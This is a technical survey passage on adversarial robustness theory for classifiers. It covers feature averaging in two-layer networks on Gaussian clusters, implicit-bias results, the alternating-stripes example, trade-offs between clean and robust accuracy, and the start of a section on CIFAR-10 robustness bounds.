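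Until recently, studies of training for probabilistic robustness used different measures, which made their methods hard to compare. *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark for such methods, covers 13 of them and reports clean accuracy, probabilistic robustness, accuracy under attack, training efficiency and how well the results carry over to new data. It argues that probabilistic robustness describes a model's overall behaviour around an input, even when some harmful perturbations exist, and may be closer to real use. The PRL results show why benchmarks must still report accuracy under attack.

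## Clusters at right angles: networks trained to near-perfect clean accuracy

Fragile and robust classifiers can be equally accurate, and which kind a network learns depends on training. Li and colleagues analyse this for a small network and a distribution of many Gaussian clusters.

### Ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions

The distribution has k cluster centres, μ₁ to μₖ. Each centre has length √d, and any two are at right angles. Each centre belongs to one of two classes, and the classes have similar numbers of centres. To draw an example, we pick a centre at random, take its class as the label y, and add Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate to the centre to get x. The training data include x and y but not the cluster x came from.

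If d = 3,072 and k = 10, with five clusters in each class, each centre has norm √d ≈ 55.4, and the noise typically has about the same norm. Any two centres are √(2d) ≈ 78.4 apart. An attack with an ℓ2 radius of half that distance, 39.2, can merge each +1 cluster with a −1 cluster, which limits every classifier to 50% robust accuracy, as with two clusters.

The classifier is a two-layer neural network. Each unit in its hidden layer, called a neuron, has a weight vector w and a constant b. It computes w·x + b and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function known as ReLU. Half the neurons raise the score and half lower it:

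f(x) = (average output of positive neurons) − (average output of negative neurons)

Training adjusts every w and b by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is close to zero when the score f(x) is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues make these assumptions:

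- The dimension d is at least of order k¹⁰.
- The number of training examples is at least of order k⁷ and at most exponential in log² d.
- The number of neurons is proportional to k.
- The step size is at most of order 1/d², and the random starting weights have a variance at most of order (step size)/k⁵.

If the number of training steps is at least of order 1/(step size) and at most about exp(√k), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, then with high probability clean accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−c log² d) for some constant c > 0, so it tends to 1. Robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is at most exp(−c log² d), again for some c > 0, so it tends to 0.

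A much more robust network of the same kind has one neuron per cluster. The neuron for cluster j outputs ReLU(μⱼ·x − d/2), which is positive on nearly all examples from that cluster and zero on nearly all others. Li and colleagues prove that this network's robust accuracy at radius √d/3 tends to 1. Its robust radius is therefore on the order of √d, compared with √(d/k) for the trained network, a gap that grows as √k with the number of clusters k.

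### How the neurons come to average

The theorem also shows that every positive neuron ends up with nearly the same weight vector, a multiple of the sum of all the +1 centres, and every negative neuron with a multiple of the sum of the −1 centres. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging.

A neuron is active on an example x when w·x + b is positive. A gradient step on a +1 example adds a small multiple of that example to the weights of every positive neuron active on it. Because the starting weights are tiny, the first step practically replaces them, and from then on every positive neuron is active on every +1 training example. The scores of the training examples also rise at almost the same rate, so the multiples stay almost equal. The weights of each positive neuron therefore contain about the same amount of every +1 centre, while the noise in the individual examples mostly cancels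 out. The positive neurons output almost nothing on −1 examples.

The binary labels don't push any neuron to specialise. A positive neuron lowers the loss whichever +1 cluster it responds to, and one that responds to all five is enough to get the label right.

### The attack, worked out

Up to a constant factor, the averaging network is

f(x) = ReLU(s₊·x) − ReLU(s₋·x)

where s₊ is the sum of the five +1 centres and s₋ the sum of the five −1 centres. At the centre μ₁ of a +1 cluster, s₊·x is d = 3,072, because the other four centres are at right angles to μ₁ and add nothing. For the same reason, s₋·x is 0.

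Now move x against the direction s₊ − s₋. This vector is a sum of k orthogonal vectors of length √d, with signs, so its length is √(kd) ≈ 175.3. For each unit of distance moved, s₊·x falls by √(kd)/2 ≈ 87.6 and s₋·x rises by the same amount. They meet, and the score reaches zero, when

δ = d/√(kd) = √(d/k) ≈ 17.5

No shorter perturbation of μ₁ causes an error. The perturbation subtracts a small multiple of each of the five +1 centres and adds a small multiple of each of the five −1 centres. Each of these ten changes has length only 5.5, but the network adds up their effects.

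The direction depends only on the label, so robust accuracy here is practically the same as the per-label accuracy in the last section. With the noise included, the distance from an example to error is very nearly Gaussian with mean 17.5 and standard deviation 1, so robust accuracy is about Φ(17.5 − δ). It falls from about 98% at δ = 15.5 to about 2% at δ = 19.5.

The clean error of this network is about one in 10⁶⁸. The limit for Gaussian clusters implies that a classifier that kept half of each cluster correct out to a radius of 39 would need a clean error below one in 10³³⁰. The more robust classifier would therefore also be more accurate, but no test could detect the difference.

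Whether a perturbation of 17.5 counts as small is debatable, since it is 22% of the length of a typical input, which is about 78. With 1,000 clusters instead of ten, it would be about 2%.

### Separate neurons are not enough

Giving each cluster its own neuron improves robustness only if the network also combines the neurons' outputs in the right way. Suppose each neuron computes ReLU(μⱼ·x) without a threshold, and the score is the sum of the outputs for the +1 clusters minus the sum for the −1 clusters. At μ₁, one neuron outputs d and the rest output zero. An attack can lower that output by a sixth and raise each of the five opposing outputs to d/6, which brings the score to zero. The perturbation has length √(d/6) ≈ 22.6, only slightly longer than for the averaging network.

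A threshold of d/2 prevents this, because small increases no longer switch the opposing neurons on. Letting the largest output decide also prevents it, because small outputs then don't add up. The distances for the ten-cluster example follow from the formulas:

| Network | Distance from a centre to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 17.5 |
| One neuron per cluster, outputs added up | 22.6 |
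| One neuron per cluster, each with threshold d/2 | 27.7 for +1, 39.2 for −1 |
| One neuron per cluster, largest output decides | 39.2 |

The network with thresholds treats the classes differently because of the convention that sgn(0) = −1. Once a perturbation of length √d/2 ≈ 27.7 has switched off the neuron for μ₁, every neuron outputs zero and the network predicts −1, which is still correct for a −1 example.

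### Training on the cluster labels

If the binary labels are the problem, more detailed labels might solve it. Li and colleagues train a second network to predict which of the k clusters an example came from. It has k outputs, each the average of a few neurons. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a binary decision, they subtract the total probability of the −1 clusters from that of the +1 clusters.

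Under the same assumptions about data, step size and starting weights, but with longer training, each neuron's weights approach a multiple of a single centre. Clean accuracy again tends to 1, and so does robust accuracy at a radius of order √d, the best possible order. Training on an example from one cluster now lowers the outputs for the other clusters, including those in its own class, so its centre is no longer added to their neurons' weights. The exponentials in softmax serve the same purpose as the threshold. Within the proven radius, the correct output exceeds every other by at least ln k, so its exponential is at least k times as large as any other and exceeds the sum of the opposing clusters' exponentials.

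The proven radius is √d/10, or 5.5 in the example, which is less than the averaging network's 17.5. It exceeds √(d/k) only with more than 100 clusters. The true radius should be much larger than the proven one, since a network that classifies by its largest output reaches 39.2.

Detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that has near-zero training loss and gets nearly all the cluster labels right, but has almost no robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k). Each cluster's weight vector is its own centre plus the sum of all centres in its class. At μ₁ the correct output is 2d, the other four +1 outputs are d, and the −1 outputs are zero. This network's distance to error is 27.7 in the ten-cluster example and approaches 2√(d/k) with many clusters. Gradient descent does not find this solution, so the robust result depends on the training method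 as well as the labels.

### The experiments

The synthetic experiment uses the same ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with 1,000 training examples and five neurons of each sign. After 100 steps on binary labels, every neuron points about equally towards all five centres of its class. After training on cluster labels, each neuron points towards one centre.

To look for the same pattern in photographs, Li and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the other five into another. They took a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, already trained on the ten original classes, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only that part. They used the average internal representation of each original class as its centre. The weights again averaged the centres when the network was trained with two labels, and separated them when it was trained with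 ten. They found the same averaging with image representations from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

They then compared robust accuracy on the synthetic data, on MNIST digits split into odd and even, and on the two-class version of CIFAR-10. For the two image datasets, they trained a ResNet18 from scratch, once with two labels and once with ten. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the ℓ2 ball whenever it leaves. On all three datasets, the network trained with ten labels stayed more accurate as the radius grew. The curves come from an attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

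This experiment turned ten outputs into a binary decision by adding up the raw outputs on each side instead of using softmax probabilities. On the synthetic clusters, this method limits the distance to about 22.6 even with perfectly separated neurons, so the experiment probably understates what cluster labels can achieve.

More training data didn't prevent averaging, even with 50,000 examples. Adversarial training on binary labels partly separated the neurons. It worked best with an attack radius of 40, about half the distance between centres, and gave slightly less robustness than training on the cluster labels.

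The image experiments support the theory less directly than the synthetic experiment does. Among the networks trained from scratch, those trained with ten labels were more robust, but this doesn't show that averaging caused the difference. The weight patterns come from a network whose earlier layers had already learned to separate the ten classes, and two representations can be close even when their images are far apart.

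### A large margin in the wrong space

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved an earlier version of the result with a different argument in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After gradient flow fits the training data, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges to the direction of a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared parameters while keeping y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. A preference like this, which comes from the training method and isn't written into the loss, is called an implicit bias.

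For a linear classifier, solving this problem gives the boundary furthest from the nearest training examples. For a two-layer network, small parameters don't imply a large distance in the input space, as the ten clusters show. Suppose the score has to be +1 or −1 at every centre, and define a network's penalty as half the sum of its squared parameters, including the weights on the neurons' outputs. A neuron shared by five centres adds at least √(5/d) to the penalty, so the fragile solution, which uses two of them, has a penalty of about 0.081. Ten separate neurons add 1/√d each, for a total of 0.180, which is more than twice as large.

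Vardi and colleagues assume that the training inputs themselves are nearly at right angles to one another. With m training examples in d dimensions, a single perturbation of order √(d/m), added or subtracted depending on the label, changes the decision on every example. The theorem requires m < d and covers only training examples, though the same perturbation also changed almost all decisions in their experiments with larger training sets.

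Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by moving from separate points to clusters. They prove that gradient flow gives high accuracy on new examples from only slightly more training examples than clusters. But a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes almost every decision. This holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights from which gradient flow reaches a low loss. The perturbation depends only on the distribution, so an attacker could compute it without seeing the trained network. If the noise is small enough, copying the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate on these data and withstands perturbations of order √d, much as comparing distances did for the line images.

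Neither paper says which function the network computes in the end. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that it is the averaging network, and Li and colleagues proved this in their setting, where the weights on the neurons' outputs stay fixed. Min and Vidal also proposed a remedy that needs no extra labels. They replace ReLU by

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

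With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A higher power sharply reduces a neuron's output when the input points in a different direction from its weights. Early in training, an ordinary positive neuron moves equally towards all the +1 centres that activate it. With p = 3, it moves most towards the centre closest to its current direction, so different neurons can settle on different centres. Higher powers also stop small outputs from adding up. At p = 2 or more, the critical radius with separate neurons rises from √(d/k) to √(d/2), or from 17.5 to 39.2 in the example.

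In 2024, the claim that training finds this solution was a conjecture, supported by a partial analysis and by simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that gradient flow with such neurons finds an optimally robust classifier for clusters of this kind, without adversarial examples in training. Changing the neurons is therefore enough to remove the low robust accuracy, even with gradient training and binary labels.

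The remedy also helped on real images. On odd and even MNIST digits, networks with higher p were more robust to perturbations with a limited largest coordinate, and slightly more accurate on clean images. The theory would suggest that their neurons learn the individual digits, but they didn't. Min and Vidal suspect that a greater variety of patterns among the neurons' outputs helped instead.

### When the best margin comes too slowly

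Even when training does head for the most robust solution, it may take impractically long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two training points on a line, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1, and a network of two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points, and gradient descent does converge to it. Once each neuron is active on only one of the points, the boundary is at

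x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t after t steps. This constant is nonzero with probability 1, so the distance between x* and 0 shrinks like 1/ln t.

They prove that x* is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) after t steps of size η, provided the biases start at zero and the weights start within a certain range. With η = 0.05, the bound is 0.0116 after a million steps. At δ = 0.99, the example at 1 then fails and the one at −1 passes, so robust accuracy is 50% although clean accuracy is 100%. A million times as many steps would only lower the bound to 0.0064.

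The shortfall guaranteed by this bound is less than 4% of the best distance, so it matters only at radii close to the maximum. The shortfall can be larger in practice. In about a tenth of the successful runs with a common random initialisation, the numerator tends to 1 or more. After a million steps the denominator is about 12, which leaves a shortfall of about 8%. Reducing it to less than 1% would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

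Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of them. Their argument is plausible, but they prove the slow dynamics only for two neurons and two points.

### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem of Li and colleagues requires the number of dimensions to be of order k¹⁰ for k clusters. If the constant were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions, and 3,072 dimensions would allow only two clusters, one per class, with nothing to average. But their simulation with ten clusters still produced averaging, even though it violated this condition and used 1,000 training examples, far fewer than k⁷ (ten million). The conditions on size therefore seem to be needed for the proof more than for the phenomenon.

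The conditions on training are harder to set aside. Li and colleagues varied the step size and the starting weights and concluded that both must be small for averaging to appear, but networks in practice usually start from larger weights. Frei and colleagues' result doesn't require small starting weights, but it describes the limit of infinitely long training with infinitely small steps. The two-neuron example shows how slowly training can approach such a limit.

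Right angles between the centres are a convenient simplification, and Frei and colleagues allow cosines of up to order 1/k. The simulations of Li and colleagues test departures from right angles only weakly, because the largest cosine they tried was 0.009, while two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018.

Raw photographs don't form round clusters at right angles, so the theory is more likely to apply to the internal representations of trained networks, where Li and colleagues found an approximate version of this structure. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to obtain robustness certificates in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. A theorem about representations bounds robust accuracy on images only when combined with a Lipschitz constant for the map from images to representations.

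## Alternating stripes: when the ball reaches the other class

The cluster centres in the last section were far apart, so a point and its near neighbours belonged to the same class. Robust accuracy uses the label y for the whole ball around x, even if some points in it belong to the other class. To illustrate this, we divide a line into stripes of width s, label them +1 and −1 in turn, and draw x uniformly from the line.

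Zhang and colleagues use this example with stripes exactly as wide as the radius. The classifier that follows the stripes has a clean error of 0 but a robust error of 1. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a clean error and a robust error of 1/2 each.

The change already sets in at smaller radii. The perfect classifier passes the robust test at x only if x is further than δ from both edges of its stripe. That leaves a band of width s − 2δ in each stripe, so

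robust accuracy of the perfect classifier = 1 − 2δ/s for δ up to s/2, and 0 beyond

(This ignores the outermost stripes, which have only one neighbour.) Its robust error is all boundary error. The constant classifier has 50% robust accuracy at every radius.

| Classifier | δ = 0 | δ = s/10 | δ = s/4 | δ = 2s/5 | δ = s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

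### The switch at a quarter of a stripe

Suppose a classifier predicts +1 everywhere, and we change its prediction to −1 on a single −1 stripe. The middle of that stripe, s − 2δ wide, now passes the robust test, but the +1 stripes on either side each lose a band of width δ, so the net gain is s − 4δ. It is therefore best to change every −1 stripe when δ < s/4 and none when δ > s/4. As δ grows, the best robust accuracy falls steadily to 50% and stays there, while the clean accuracy of the classifier that achieves it drops abruptly from 100% to 50% at δ = s/4.

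A theorem by Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, shows that no third classifier can beat both. As with the crosses between the line images, a +1 point and a −1 point at most 2δ apart can't both pass, because their midpoint lies in both balls. For equally likely classes, the theorem shows that this is the only obstacle. The lowest possible robust error is half the largest share of one class that can be matched with the other using only pairs at most 2δ apart. Pydi and Jog note that Bhagoji and colleagues had obtained a similar result.

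For the stripes, we can match each point at distance t on one side of an edge with the point at distance 2δ − t on the other side. When 4δ is at most s, the matched points fill a band of width 2δ on each side of every edge, which is 4δ of each stripe's width. The lowest robust error is therefore 2δ/s, which the perfect classifier attains. From δ = s/4 onwards, we can match every point, and no classifier has robust accuracy above 50%.

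### How far apart the classes must be

The midpoint argument also gives the general condition for 100% robust accuracy, which is that the regions where the two classes occur must be at least 2δ apart. Pydi and Jog state this condition in their 2022 paper. If the regions are more than 2δ apart, assigning each input to the nearer class achieves 100% robust accuracy, as it did for the line images.

When the gap between the classes is exactly 2δ, 100% robust accuracy may be impossible. In the four-point example at δ = 1, the points 1 and −1 are both at distance 1 from 0. The classifier's label at 0 is wrong for at least one of them, so that point fails. If the points exactly 2δ from the other class have probability zero, 100% robust accuracy is still possible.

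The stripes touch, so they violate the condition at every positive radius. If we put an empty gap of width g between neighbouring stripes, a classifier that changes its decision halfway across each gap has 100% robust accuracy at every radius below g/2.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) gives a high-dimensional example with no gaps between classes. The inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit cube, and each of ten classes occupies a tenth of its volume. If a classifier has perfect clean accuracy, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5 can cause an error on at least 94% of inputs, whatever the dimension.

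The reason is that the cube has an inequality much like the Gaussian one. If a set has probability p of at least 1/2, expanding it by δ gives a set with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + δ√(2π)). The inputs outside any one class have probability 0.9, and expanding that set by 0.5 raises its probability to at least Φ(1.28 + 1.25) ≈ 99.4%. So at most about 0.56% of all inputs are in that class and more than 0.5 away from every other class. Summing over the ten classes, a perfect classifier has robust accuracy of at most about 5.6% at this radius. A constant classifier gets 10%, so it beats any perfect classifier here, as it did on the stripes.

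Images don't fill the cube, and Ding and colleagues also trained a network on images with a wide gap between classes. They rounded every pixel of the MNIST digits to 0 or 1, which hardly changes how the digits look. Any two different rounded images differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so they are at least 1 apart in both ℓ2 distance and largest coordinate difference. The network reached a clean accuracy of 97.65%, with a proven robust error of 3.00% when they limited the largest coordinate of the perturbation. On the original digits, the same method could only bring the proven robust error down to 37.70%.

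### Three ways to judge a perturbed point

On the stripes, a point that moves into the next stripe acquires a different true label, and the perfect classifier correctly reports the change. Robust accuracy counts that as a failure. The three criteria of Diochnos and colleagues, which already mattered for the line images, therefore give different results here. Their names, with what each compares to the decision at the perturbed point x′, are:

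- Corrupted instance: the true label of x, as in robust accuracy.
- Prediction change: the decision at x.
- Error region: the true label of x′.

Gourdeau and colleagues call the first "constant-in-the-ball" and the third "exact-in-the-ball", terms that Pydi and Jog match with those of Diochnos and colleagues.

At δ = s, every ball reaches into a neighbouring stripe. For each criterion, the table gives the share of points that satisfy it under every perturbation.

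| Classifier | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Constant | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The constant classifier does better on the first two criteria but much worse on the third, because every ball now contains points whose true label is −1. The gap on the third criterion is smaller at δ = s/4, where a quarter of the points still meet that criterion under the constant classifier.

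The right criterion depends on whether the perturbation changes the object itself or only the measurement of it. Suppose a post office charges more for parcels over two kilos. If a faulty scale adds 100 grams to the reading, the right price still depends on the parcel's actual weight, so the original label counts. If the sender puts another 100 grams in the box, the right price depends on the new weight. Diochnos and colleagues describe the aim under the corrupted-instance criterion as finding the original input's label from a corrupted copy, which fits the case of the faulty scale.

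If the true label is constant on the ball, the first and third criteria agree. All three agree if the decision at x is also correct. Most work on robustness assumes a constant true label for photographs and small radii, but this can fail at larger radii. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a CIFAR-10 image whose true class changes under a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 6, which is twelve times the radius in the cube example.

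The error-region criterion is also hard to apply, because it requires the true label of every perturbed point. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) calls it inconvenient for this reason, and warns that authors who confuse the definitions can appear to contradict each other when they don't.

A classifier that is slightly wrong can also be far from robust under the error-region criterion. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are random strings of n bits. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of these strings, an attacker can start from half of them and reach a misclassified string by flipping about 1.17√n bits. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. Only a perfect classifier is exempt from this limit, because it has no error region.

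### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

Image networks trained for robustness usually lose some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) argues that this loss may be inevitable and constructs a distribution for which it is.

The first feature equals the label y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly correlated with y. The perturbation may change every feature by up to 2η, so the limit is on its ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute change to any feature) rather than its Euclidean length.

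With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak features has a clean accuracy of Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%. An attack can shift each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, changing its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reducing the classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every classifier on these data. With a clean accuracy of at least 99%, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with at least 96% it is at most 76%. The argument is short. In 5% of the examples, the first feature is wrong and the weak ones, taken together, point to the right label. A classifier with at most 1% error can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack makes the other 95% of examples look exactly the same, with the first feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other, except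 that now the first feature is right. A classifier that follows it at most a fifth of the time is right on at most 19% of all examples. (In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label. The classifier can gain there only by making clean errors elsewhere, which is a worse use of the same 1%.)

This trade-off depends on the choice of norm. The attack has a Euclidean length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, but reversing the first feature takes a length of only 2. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the averaging classifier has a robust accuracy of Φ(2.5) ≈ 99.4%, so it has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the first feature. Trade-offs also occur for Euclidean perturbations, as in the example of the precise and strong features, but they need a different arrangement of the data.

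### Is the definition to blame?

Suggala and colleagues attribute the trade-off to keeping the label y across the whole ball. They propose counting a perturbation from x to x′ as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives both points the same label, and the classifier under test agrees with that label at x but not at x′. They prove that there is no trade-off under this definition if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible. Minimising clean error plus any multiple of this adversarial error then gives a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy.

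On the stripes, the perfect classifier then has no adversarial error at any radius. All of the constant classifier's mistakes count as clean errors, so it has no adversarial error either, and only clean accuracy distinguishes the two.

This definition also largely rules out the attack on Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. After the attack, a typical example has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. For naturally drawn inputs with those values, the odds are more than three million to one that the correct label is −1, so the most accurate reference also changes its label to −1.

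That objection is reasonable if the attacked input really has become a member of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues are instead concerned with models that rely on brittle features people ignore. A person who looked only at the first feature would see no change. Suggala and colleagues accept that the trade-off returns when the reference isn't the most accurate classifier, so the new definition resolves the question only for those who accept that classifier as the reference.

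Their results for the usual definition are more useful here. Consider the objective

clean error + λ × (additional error caused by perturbations)

With λ = 1, the objective is the robust error. The paper proves that if some classifier has the best possible clean accuracy and keeps its decision constant on the δ-ball around almost every input, then every classifier that minimises the objective also has the best possible clean accuracy. If no classifier meets both conditions, a large enough λ forces a loss of clean accuracy. A classifier with the best possible clean accuracy may not minimise the objective, because equally accurate classifiers may differ in robustness.

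The stripes are a case of the second kind, and we can compute the critical λ. The perfect classifier scores 0 + λ × 2δ/s and the constant one scores 1/2, so the constant one has the lower, better score once λ exceeds s/(4δ). At δ = s/10, this threshold is 2.5. With λ = 1, the perfect classifier is still the most robust one available at that radius, even though its robust accuracy is only 80%. A robust accuracy below 100% therefore doesn't prove that there is a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar switch for their training method TRADES, which on the stripes tends to the perfect classifier when the robustness term has little weight and to the constant one when it has a lot.

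Noisy labels can also make 100% accuracy impossible without creating a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Suggala and colleagues draw inputs evenly from two squares with a gap of 2 between them. In one square, 70% of the labels are +1, and in the other, 70% are −1. Both labels occur throughout both squares, so no classifier does better than 70%. A boundary halfway between the squares achieves 70% clean accuracy, and 70% robust accuracy at any radius below 1. In their experiments, linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples had a clean error of 30% up to a radius of 1, and the error could rise beyond that.

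Liu describes a trade-off of a different kind, for one specified perturbation of each input. Let A be the clean accuracy and S the share of decisions that the perturbation leaves unchanged. For two classes, Liu's formula for the accuracy after the perturbation amounts to

AS + (1 − A)(1 − S)

which treats being right and keeping the decision as independent. With S = 30%, raising the clean accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers the accuracy after perturbation from 46% to 34%, because the perturbation corrects many of the mistakes. This can't happen with robust accuracy, since an example that is wrong at ρ = 0 has already failed.

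### Whether real images leave enough room

We can check the 2δ condition against the distances that Yang and colleagues measured in four image collections, using the largest coordinate difference.

| Images | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

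The last two figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All four collections meet the condition, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in these tasks.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns overlapping classes. Both theorems are correct, and the two groups disagree about which kind of distribution photographs resemble. The measurements support Yang and colleagues, though they acknowledge that they measured finite samples and that rarer images of opposite classes may be closer together. They argue that such images must be too rare to affect accuracy on the test sets.

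The table gives a weaker guarantee for Euclidean perturbations. Two images that differ by 0.212 in one coordinate are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance, so the guarantee covers radii up to 0.106. The true Euclidean distances are probably much larger, because different photographs differ in thousands of coordinates, but these measurements don't show that.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a theorem that does not assume any gap. They allow classifiers of any shape and compare the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one at radius δ. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant multiple of √δ apart, or a constant multiple of δ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The theorem requires the probability of each label to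 vary continuously and change steadily across the boundary, so it does not apply to the stripes, where that probability jumps.

They contrast this with results for simple classifiers. Nakkiran, whose argument they summarise, found a problem on which linear classifiers can't be both accurate and robust, and blamed the restriction to simple classifiers. They say the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is also about linear classifiers, but it holds for any classifier.

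An earlier bound by two of the same authors was of order δ^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.9985 in 3,072 dimensions with δ = 0.01, so it was useless for images. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, but the constant in front typically still grows with it, in direct proportion when the case is smooth. The version for finite data needs at least δ^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3, which is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ for ten features and δ = 0.1.

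The theorem also bounds a distance, not a loss of accuracy. If both edges of a stripe of width s move inwards by s/2, the stripe disappears and every point that was in it is misclassified. A shift of the boundary has little effect on accuracy only where the regions are wide compared with the shift.

### Limits on classifiers and limits on training

The limits for the stripes, the 2δ condition and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues hold for every classifier, even one built with full knowledge of the distribution, but each applies only to distributions that meet its conditions. Nobody has shown that photographs meet these conditions at the usual radii, so the loss of clean accuracy in image networks has so far been shown only for known training methods.

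Yang and colleagues looked for its cause in three robust training methods, including adversarial training and TRADES. All three left large gaps between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods and raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Because dropout improved both, the networks trained without it had not reached any limit set by the data.

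A shortage of examples is another possible cause. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites a theorem about a distribution on which any learning algorithm needs on the order of √d/log d times as many labelled examples for robust accuracy as for clean accuracy, when the perturbation's largest coordinate is bounded. The theorem does not rule out the existence of a robust classifier. Additional unlabelled examples can considerably reduce the number of labelled ones needed.

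Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation. With few training images, adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones in clean accuracy. If the robust networks had lacked only data, adding more should have helped them catch up.

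Ordinary training has the opposite problem, which can persist even with unlimited data. When the inputs occupy only a few of the available dimensions, weights in the unused dimensions don't affect predictions on natural inputs, so many classifiers share the best possible clean accuracy. Suggala and colleagues prove that, in this setting, gradient descent from random starting weights with high probability reaches one of these classifiers that small changes to each coordinate can make wrong on at least 95% of inputs. A robust classifier with the same clean accuracy exists, but training for clean accuracy alone doesn't favor it.

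Some methods let the user choose how much weight to give clean examples, and the effect of this weight on robustness varies. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling a setting that controls the weight raised the clean accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks by 0.4 and 0.7 points. At the largest perturbation size tested, the larger network's accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but the smaller network's rose by 1.4.

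## CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5: bounding a number that cannot be computed

For clusters and stripes, formulas give robust accuracy exactly. Nobody has such a formula for a trained image network, so researchers bound its robust accuracy from above and below. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a frog or a truck. Networks learn from 50,000 of the photographs, and the other 10,000 are the test set. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, scaled to between 0 and 1, so each photograph has 3,072 coordinates, as in the earlier examples.

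The customary Euclidean radius is 0.5, enough to shift every value in an image by about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The other customary test on these images limits the change in each value to 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Bunzel (2026) calls the Euclidean limit the weaker threat in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones. However, only the Euclidean limit allows a large change to a single value.

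### The highest of ten scores

With ten classes, a network computes ten scores, and its decision is the class with the highest one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the standard leaderboard for such networks, define robust accuracy as the share of data points on which the classifier predicts the correct class for all allowed perturbations. Subtracting the highest wrong score from the correct one turns this back into a question about a sign:

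m(x) = (score of class y) − (highest score of any other class)

If we count ties as errors, an image passes the test when m(x + ρ) > 0 for every ρ of length at most 0.5.

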